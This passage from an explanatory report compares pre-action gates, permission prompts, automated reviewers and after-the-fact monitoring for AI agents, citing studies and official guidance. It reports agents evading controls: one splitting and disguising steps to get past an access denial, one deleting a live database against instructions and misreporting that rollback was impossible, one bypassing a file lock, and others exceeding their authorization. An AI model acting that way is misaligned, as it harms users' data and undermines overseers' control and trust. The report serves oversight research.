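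Cordon, the researchers' own system, stopped all 45. It makes the agent's file changes in a copy of the real files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each change or message draws on. Before anything becomes final, Cordon checks the steps together, then releases or discards the results. In the outage example, it would detect that the Slack message derives from a log containing a key.

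Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the weakness that Cordon addresses, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The test shows that such harm can get past ordinary defenses, but not how often it does in practice.

Cordon also complicates the argument for later review. Its reviewer benefits from seeing several steps, but sees them before any message has left the system. If the message can wait until the end of the task, the reviewer can see the whole sequence without letting the harm happen. Correction keeps its advantage when waiting isn't practical, for example when an agent needs a customer's reply before it can decide what to do next.

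### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI has used after-the-fact review on a large scale to monitor the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole session, including the user's messages, the agent's private reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It looks for behavior that conflicts with the user's wishes or the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it gives any problem a category and a severity level, and suspicious cases go to people for review.

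The monitor therefore has more information than the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, which do not see the agent's private reasoning.

Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate each one. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the system, so fewer than 1,000 were genuine incidents. No real session reached the top severity level, which is for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan.

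In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split its work into small steps so that none looked obviously wrong. It then switched to an approach that respected the restriction. A check that evaluated each step separately before it ran might have approved them all. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but didn't end them. Reviewing actions afterwards can therefore help prevent future harm even when there is nothing left to repair.

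The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, and it found others that might have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, but employees probably report the most obvious problems, so matching them is a fairly easy test. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses incidents in real use, so nobody can tell whether the lack of top-severity alerts means that agents did nothing that serious or that the monitor missed something. The monitor also did perfectly in tests where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says those tests were easier than real use in several respects.

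According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI thinks that shortening its monitor's delays would improve security and could eventually allow checks before actions take effect. This suggests that OpenAI reviews sessions afterwards partly because thorough review is still slow, and not because it thinks correction is better in principle. If a model could instantly read the whole session so far, there would be much less reason to let the agent act first. Even then, the model couldn't see what the agent would do next, and the first few steps in getting around an access restriction might still look harmless.

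OpenAI released its Auto-review gate about a month after the report on monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues don't regard it as a replacement for monitoring, because an agent hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

OpenAI (2026) reports that it combines Auto-review with later checks when running Codex internally. If security software reports something unusual, another model reads Codex's logs to find out what the user asked for and what the agent did. It then helps the security team decide whether this was normal behavior, an innocent mistake or something that needs further investigation.

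### When nobody notices the mistake

The main difficulty with correcting agents afterwards is that an undo button doesn't help users who think everything went well. Silent failures like Althoubi's misplaced edits pose this problem even when the old file is easy to restore.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and displays a record of its steps.

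In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's record listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

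The pizza order supports the advice to judge the result, because a look in the cart would have revealed the mistake. The second study also supports it. It compared different displays of finished work and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

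For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the original. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73% for the original. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the original.

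These studies don't show that people would do better if they reviewed actions beforehand, because they covered questions that the agent answered by searching the web and didn't compare review before an action with review after it. A person who overlooks an estimated price in a finished answer might also approve a purchase based on it. But a permission prompt at least requires the user to respond, whereas nobody has to open the record of a finished task.

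Some defenders of undo think it makes missed errors less important. The blogger miclchen writes in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that "you don't need perfect monitoring if you can undo the damage." Suppose a monitor catches a share p of harmful actions in time, and a share r of actions are reversible. A harmful action does lasting damage only if the monitor misses it and it is irreversible, so the simplest estimate of the share that do lasting damage is (1 − p)(1 − r). If p is 90% and r is 80%, the estimate is 2%.

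miclchen warns that this estimate may be too low, because the actions that are hardest to detect, such as subtle leaks of information, may also be the hardest to undo. The estimate also assumes that somebody eventually finds every reversible action that the monitor missed. If later review finds only a share q of those, the result is (1 − p)(1 − rq). When q is one half, which is close to the participants' success rate in the third study, 6% of harmful actions do lasting damage, three times the original estimate.

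Another answer is to have models review the results, since they can read every record and don't get bored. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a model-based reviewer that scores a finished task against a list of criteria. It gives screenshots more weight than the agent's claims, so it might have detected that an item was missing from the pizza order. It also checks for side effects the user didn't ask for.

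Its developers found that reviewers who see only the final state, or a few selected moments, do worse on long tasks. A model reviewing a long task therefore needs to examine the steps as well as the result, even though some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

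## The case for deciding by reversibility and stakes

Version control lets people restore a file after a mistaken edit, but nobody can recall an email sent to the wrong person. People who hold the third position would therefore require a check before actions that are high-stakes and hard to undo. They would let agents take other actions without one and review those later.

### What official guidance asks for

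Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States now give this advice in joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026). It asks for human approval particularly where actions "have high impact or are difficult to reverse", such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. It says organizations should classify actions by "potential impact, likelihood and reversibility", and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

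The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs security patches also obeys a request to "clean up the firewall logs". Investigators need these files, even small ones, to find other harm, so deleting them can prevent people from correcting many actions later.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more specific about what needs approval. It lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior such as opening a database outside the agent's job, and anything the user has chosen to approve personally. Its examples of irreversible actions are "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments".

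Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts actions into three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS argues that a single rule for all actions either "slows every routine action to a crawl" or lets a serious one through.

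IMDA describes how one company, Dayos, applied such tiers to an agent that handles its internal IT tickets. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went into a tier where the agent acts on its own and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the last 10%, which include security changes.

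These authorities don't all trust agents equally. The six cybersecurity agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so for them approval is a second precaution. ASD (2026) repeated in July that people should approve "high-impact or sensitive actions", which covers some actions that are easy to reverse.

### Comparing expected costs

The guidance leaves open how much harm justifies a gate. An expected-cost comparison gives a rough answer. It needs these quantities:

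- **N** is the number of proposed actions, and **D** is how many of them are dangerous.
- **d** is the cost of checking one action beforehand, including the delay.
- **m** is the gate's miss rate, **f** is its false-block rate, and **w** is the cost of one wrongly blocked action.
- **c** is the cost of monitoring one action afterwards, including false alarms.
- **q** is the share of dangerous actions that later review finds.
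- **h** is the harm that a dangerous action does before someone corrects it, and **r** is the cost of the repair.
- **H** is the harm that a dangerous action does if nobody ever finds it.

A gate alone costs the delay, the wrongly blocked work and the harm it misses:

N × d + (N − D) × f × w + D × m × H

Later correction alone costs the monitoring plus the loss from each dangerous action:

N × c + D × L, where L = q × (h + r) + (1 − q) × H

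L is the average loss from a dangerous action when only later review follows it. Reversibility lowers L by making h and r small, and high stakes raise it by making H large.

If an organization already reviews actions afterwards, adding a gate is worthwhile when the loss it prevents exceeds what it costs to run:

D × (1 − m) × L > N × d + (N − D) × f × w

Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode are 17% of dangerous actions missed and 0.4% of safe actions blocked. At those rates, the gate would stop about 8 of the dangerous actions, let about 2 through, and block about 40 safe ones. Five out of six blocks would be wrong, but each wrong block may do very little harm.

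The remaining inputs are assumptions. Each check takes one second of a developer's time, a wrong block takes one minute, and monitoring takes 60 minutes in total and finds 80% of the dangerous actions. Running the gate then takes about 207 minutes, and adding it to later review saves time overall once L exceeds about 25 minutes. The table shows the total developer time, in minutes, if all 10 dangerous actions are of one kind.

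| Dangerous action | Loss if found (h + r) | Loss if never found (H) | Gate alone | Later correction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edit to a file with saved versions | 10 | 60 | 309 | 260 | 301 |
| Password copied into a shared log | 100 | 1,000 | 1,907 | 2,860 | 743 |
| Deletion of data with no backup | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,907 | 10,060 | 1,967 |

Later correction alone is the least burdensome option for the bad edits, which fits auto mode, where edits inside the project folder skip the reviewer. For the deletions, nearly all the benefit comes from the gate, because finding the loss early doesn't bring the data back. Using both checks helps most with the leaked password, since a developer who finds the leak in time can replace the password.

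These results depend heavily on the base rate. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, instead of 1 in 1,000, L would have to exceed about 250 minutes for the gate to be worth using. The calculation also assumes that later review is as likely to catch dangerous actions the gate missed as any others, although a subtle mistake might get past both. Finally, the formula uses an average, which counts a small chance of ruin the same as a series of small losses. A company that one leak could destroy has good reason to be more cautious than the formula implies.

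For a public post, the harm grows while the post stays up, so the exposure window matters more. Suppose a bot writes 10,000 posts, 10 of them harmful, and keep the gate's error rates from the coding example. All the inputs here are assumptions:

- A person checks each post, which costs 50 cents including the wait. A wrongly blocked post costs $5.
- A harmful post does $10 of damage per minute for five hours, after which hardly anyone new sees it. If nobody removes it, the damage is $3,000.
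- Monitoring costs 2 cents a post and finds 90% of the harmful ones. Each removal costs $100, including an apology.

| Exposure window of the posts that moderators find | Gate alone | Later correction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $10,300 | $4,550 | $6,140 |
| 30 minutes | $10,300 | $6,800 | $6,522 |
| 60 minutes | $10,300 | $9,500 | $6,981 |
| 120 minutes | $10,300 | $14,900 | $7,899 |

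Later correction alone is cheapest if moderators remove harmful posts within about 26 minutes. If removal takes longer, it is cheaper to use the gate as well. For an operator who can use only one of the two, the gate becomes cheaper than correction when removal takes more than about 69 minutes. Both thresholds are lower if most readers arrive soon after publication.

The gate would be worth adding, however fast the moderators are, if the bot had ten times the audience or if each check cost much less. With ten times the audience, harmful posts would do ten times the damage per minute. Even if moderators immediately deleted every harmful post they found, the 10% they never found would do enough damage to justify the gate. If a model with the same error rates checked each post for one cent, the gate would prevent more damage than it cost at any exposure window. So the case for letting a bot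 post first depends on checks being slow or expensive, as well as on takedowns being quick.

### Holds, copies and narrower approvals

One design between a full gate and a takedown is a hold, which delays an action for a fixed time and then releases it unless someone objects. Gmail's five-second cancellation period is a very short hold. In the posting-bot example, a ten-minute hold would shorten each exposure window by ten minutes if the monitor reads posts while they wait, but it would not stop a mistake that takes a day to notice.

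A hold keeps work moving because nobody has to answer, but this means treating silence as consent. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on controlling agents, rules that out for consequential actions and says the software should stop if the operator is unavailable. IMDA likewise recommends denying an action when its approvers can't be reached. AWS suggests a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. A hold therefore suits a routine post better than a payment.

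In another design, which Cordon also uses for files, the agent works in a copy until a person or program has checked the changes. Programmers already do this with worktrees (separate working copies of a project) and with draft pull requests, which show colleagues a proposed change before it joins the main code. In UT Austin's lecture, agents can edit a worktree automatically and people are notified about a draft, but deployment requires approval. The reviewer can judge a finished result while mistakes are still confined to the copy. Like Cordon, this design doesn't help when the agent needs an outsider's reply before it can continue.

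When a person does have to approve an action, the approval can be too broad. UT Austin's lecture describes an agent on Replit, a coding platform, that erased a live database in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told it not to change the code, but the agent still had working credentials, and nobody saw the exact change before it ran. The lecture proposes tying each approval to one exact action.

Suppose an agent has to publish a makeup quiz for one student. It prepares a request that specifies the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times and the questions. Software computes a digest of the request, which is a short code that changes if any of those details change. A person approves that digest. The approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once. Just before publishing, the software checks that the student hasn't already attempted the quiz and that nobody else has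 published it. If anything has changed, the agent has to submit a new request.

Requiring approval for each exact action prevents an agent from treating "fix the grades" as permission to email the whole class. But a person still has to read every request, and can mistakenly approve a message to the wrong recipient.

### Approving a bot instead of each edit

Wikipedia's editors deal with a similar problem by approving a bot's task once, instead of approving each edit. The English edition's bot policy requires most bots to get this approval before they start a task.

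The operator files a public request that describes exactly what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, which is made up of experienced volunteers, then usually permits a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and fixes any mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group can approve the task, and the bot can edit without anyone reviewing each change first. A completely new task usually needs a new request.

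After approval, the policy relies on correction. Bots should normally work slowly enough for people to review their edits, customarily making no more than 20 a minute unless the group explicitly allows more. The operator has to repair any damage. The group can revoke its approval, and any administrator can immediately block a bot that runs without approval.

This makes d tiny in the formula, because one approval covers thousands of edits. It works partly because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, and partly because the approved tasks are narrow. For example, Wikipedia generally doesn't allow unsupervised bots to correct spelling, because a programmer can't foresee every case where an unusual spelling is right. Editors have made an exception for reverting vandalism, where they accept some false positives.

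A program that renames categories will probably do next month what it did in its trial. An agent built on a language model is harder to judge from a trial, because it chooses its own steps and may meet a situation the trial never covered. The six cybersecurity agencies recommend a looser version of the same idea, in which an organization gives an agent more access and independence in stages and takes them back after failures.

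Wikipedia also has stricter rules for bots that could do more damage. Operators of bots with administrator powers must watch them closely during trials and shut them down at the first sign of a fault. For bots that create articles in bulk, the policy suggests putting the new pages in a project's work area, where people can review each one before moving it to the public encyclopedia.

### Classifying actions before they happen

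This approach depends on knowing in advance which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for the tools that agents use.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| Restorable | A saved earlier state, which nobody outside has seen change | Act, then notify |
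| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without approval |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the user the agent works for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may provide this record, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to restore a deleted account.

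Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels. Of the others, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and 6 in a more reversible one. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, and no independent reviewer took part, so the mismatch isn't an error rate. But if one small team's ratings differ on half the sample, two companies could easily use the same five classes and put gates in different places.

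Tool makers can also supply the labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes for 481 tools. The marks disagreed with the researchers' own labels about whether the agent should ask first for 61 tools, and 20 of those would have run without asking under the makers' marks. A maker may also have an interest in making a tool look safe. *L3M* (2026) describes agent software that computes each tool's tier from the effects the tool could have. A tool may be declared less reversible than its computed tier, but the software will not start if a tool is declared more reversible.

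Agents aren't reliable judges of reversibility either. The agent that erased the database on Replit wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. ASD (2026) describes the opposite problem in an August notice. An agent changing a booking removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and then couldn't put the customer back. A change to a list looks reversible, but the agent may lack the authority to reverse it.

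Dayos's lowest tier has a similar weakness. Dayos considers everything in that tier fully reversible, including access requests. If the agent grants access to the wrong person, an engineer can withdraw it later, but that person may already have read confidential files.

When nobody knows the right class, the designer has to choose a default. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown tool as irreversible. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a mandatory questionnaire for automated decisions in government, uses reversibility to help set a system's impact level, and some requirements for human involvement rise with that level. But the government instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know, which makes the system look safer on questions about risk. The drawback of the cautious default is that new tools will interrupt people until someone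 classifies them.

Operators can sometimes make an action more reversible by saving the earlier state first. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, the software must confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. Otherwise, the action returns to its original class. Even with a copy, a simple restore can do damage. In their tests, restoring a whole file erased any edits a colleague had made since.

*POLAR* also presents its own gate, which checks before each action whether the agent could recover from it. People specify by hand which actions reverse or compensate for which others, and the gate scores each planned sequence from 0 to 1 for recoverability and blocks anything below 0.8. In simulated customer-service work with six models and three kinds of business, the gate improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations. It helped four of the six models with airline tasks, but the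 two models that had done best without it got worse at both airline and retail tasks.

These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they may understate how useful the gate was. But customers often want things that are hard to undo, such as a final purchase. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to ask the customer but a poor reason to refuse, and the published comparison tested only refusal.

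### Small steps that add up

Even if every single action is labeled correctly, the labels can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, like the key that leaks through a Slack summary of the logs. An agent can also leak text from a private file by opening a web page, which usually looks safe. If the agent puts the text into the address it requests, the site's owner receives it.

*G-CARB* (2026) shows why measuring harm per step hides this problem. If one step in a 200-step run leaks data, the harm rate is 0.5%. In a 1,000-step run, the same leak gives a rate of 0.1%, although the victim is no better off. The paper therefore measures whether the whole run caused harm.

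It also proves that a gate with no record of the agent's earlier steps may have to stop many harmless messages to limit harm. Suppose a share p of runs end in a harmful message, and the rest end in a harmless message that looks identical to the gate. The gate has to let both through with the same probability, x, so the share of runs that cause harm is p × x. To keep that share at or below a limit α, x can be at most α/p, so the gate has to stop at least 1 − α/p of the harmless messages. If 10% of runs are harmful and the limit is 1%, it has to stop at least 90% of the harmless messages. A gate that records whether the agent has read a private file can tell some of these runs apart.

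Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate with this kind of memory on recorded runs. Once the agent has read any data, the gate requires approval before any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The researchers could trace each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The gate would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have required it for 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler rule. Because the runs were recorded, the test doesn't show whether a user would have answered the requests correctly.

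Harm can also add up across steps of the same kind. POLAR scores a sequence by its least recoverable step, so one irreversible step brings the whole score to zero. But if an agent cancels 100 bookings, and each cancellation incurs a $50 fee and scores 0.9, the sequence also scores 0.9 and passes, despite costing $5,000. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reserves the top level of its severity scale for sequences in which each consequential action is worse than the one before, such as copying data out and then deleting it, so 100 equal losses wouldn't qualify.

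*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes checking the running total. Software applies each step's predicted effect in turn to a model of the system and tests the result against fixed limits at set points. A plan that breaks a limit is ineligible, however cheap it is. Similarly, under the budget that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for compensable actions, the agent could pay up to, say, $500 in cancellation fees before it had to ask. These limits work well for things that software can count, such as fees or deleted records, but they are much harder to set for confidential details that an agent gives away a few at a time.

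## How often gates miss harm or block good work

The comparisons above assumed a gate that misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of safe ones. Anthropic measured those rates for its automated reviewer on its own data, but the reviewer's rates were much worse in outside tests. The accuracy of people who answer permission prompts varies just as widely, depending on what the prompt shows and how many came before it.

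### People answering permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

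Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's block rate stayed flat.

The two kinds of check also tended to miss the same commands. Testers approved 800 commands that the reviewer blocked, and they refused 6 of the 116 that the reviewer missed. The other 110 got past both. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. Adding these testers to the reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

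The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because the project wasn't theirs and a bad approval had no consequences for them. Someone might read a command more closely if it targeted their own company's database. The drop from 17% to 5% is also a comparison between different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command, and testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either side of this experiment.

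Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. This suggests that they read what they are approving when the question interests them, but it doesn't measure how well they spot harm, since they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

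For its other comparison, Anthropic used sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

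This avoids the problem of testers with nothing at stake, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall even if the agent did just as much damage.

### What the prompt shows

In two smaller studies, people caught far more. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching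 actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

The participants' job was easier than that of Anthropic's testers in several ways. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language instead of showing a shell command. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants repeatedly encountered reasons to refuse, whereas the testers encountered one.

Some approvals that count as misses may also have been deliberate. Of these participants, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, though the user hadn't asked it to. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

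Yan gave another 44 participants a model that reviewed the actions first. It referred all seven overreaching actions and three necessary ones to the participant. The participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. When a gate refers doubtful cases to a person, its miss rate on those cases can't be lower than the person's.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts would help with harm that depends on earlier steps. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

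Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

- With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well, they approved 32.5%.
- With the same facts arranged around a statement of what the action would do overall, they approved 24.2%.

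The gap between the last two could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, but they also became more suspicious of good requests and took twice as long to decide.

| Who reviewed the actions | Harmful share of the prompts | Harmful actions approved | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 86% | Not published |
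| Yan's participants, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 40% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short prompt | Half | 55% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, fullest display | Half | 24% | 14% |

If 10 of 10,000 actions were unsafe and people kept the error rates in the table, replacing the short prompt with the fullest display would stop about three more unsafe actions and almost 600 more good ones. In practice, people who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests, including fewer of the unsafe ones.

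### Automated reviewers on their makers' tests

Anthropic measured auto mode's 0.4% false-block rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured the 17% miss rate on only 52 overeager actions from real sessions, about nine of which the reviewer let through. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions probably matters more than their number. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which might well be harder for a reviewer to catch too.

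In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might have asked to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force push. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user's approval of something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

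OpenAI's traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test its reviewer, Auto-review, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager ones. Synthetic cases may be more obvious than real ones, so this result isn't evidence that Auto-review beats auto mode.

In a test of how much good work it blocks, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Counting the other 0.9% as false blocks assumes that the users were right. Since people approve nearly everything, some of those denials may have been correct.

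On these numbers, either reviewer would be much better than a person who approves prompts without checking them. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully examines every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". Its experiment suggests that such people are rare, at least among paid testers late in a session.

### When the request is ambiguous

The first independent test of auto mode produced very different results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In every task, the user's purpose is clear but the request leaves something open, such as which files the agent may delete or how much damage the action could do.

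Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

Of these actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which skip the reviewer. Cleanup tasks were the most affected, with a miss rate of 92.9%. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, the agent edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Auto mode exempts project edits on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the shell, but here they often didn't.

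Even among the 160 actions that the reviewer did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

In the earlier coding example, adding the gate to later review was worthwhile once the average dangerous action did damage equal to more than about 25 minutes of work. With a miss rate of 70% and a false-block rate of 32%, that threshold would rise to about 19 hours. This assumes that all 10,000 actions are as ambiguous as those in the test. Ji and colleagues describe their result as reflecting "a fundamentally different workload" rather than contradicting Anthropic's 17%.

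### Rules that nobody told the reviewer

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found what made these tasks so hard. They ran the same 128 tasks with Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They replaced the original study's labels, which came from a language model, with a fixed answer key listing what the agent may change in each task.

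Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). The reviewers barely distinguished authorized actions from out-of-scope ones. Codex's, for example, blocked 10% of the authorized actions and 7% of the out-of-scope ones. Each reviewer judged only its own agent's proposals, so the percentages can't be used to rank the products. Codex's agent proposed far more out-of-scope actions than the other two.

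In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. According to the answer key, the agent may delete only files that belong to a user called alex, are in the development area and are part of one component. The request doesn't mention these limits. The agent proposes deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approves.

This was the usual pattern. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the agent's tool results, so no reviewer, however intelligent, could have worked out those rules.

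Stronger models therefore helped little. With a more capable model from the same company, misses rose from 77 to 82 for Codex's reviewer and from 25 to 26 for Qwen Code's. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the system prompted it to reason about a doubtful action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorized actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

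Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the missing rules to each request and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Misses, rules unstated | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, rules unstated | False blocks, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for unstated rules differ from the original runs because the reviewers are inconsistent. In three rounds with the same requests, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. A difference of a few points between two published miss rates may therefore reflect only this inconsistency.

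Both error rates fell, although lowering one usually raises the other. The rules had an even larger effect on the agents. When all three products reran the tasks from the start with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the reviewers had no harm to catch. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

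In ordinary use, someone has to write those rules. Yang and colleagues didn't test partial rules. They took theirs from the answer key, so the rules they tested were complete and correct. Yan found that people are reluctant to commit in advance. A third group of participants could set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked about overreach, they approved two-thirds of it, and they blocked less overreach than the participants who had no rules.

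Not every agent obeys the rules it is given. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether three models would get around a lock on a file. When the project's written instructions prohibited this, two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still sometimes bypassed the lock.

A permission prompt has one advantage in cases like the experiment files, because the user knows whose files they meant. But it only helps if it shows who owns the files and the user reads it.

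### What the reviewer still misses

Some errors remained after the rules were clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears only in an earlier search result. The models that Yang and colleagues tested missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they were given the rules but no tool results, and 4% when they were given both.

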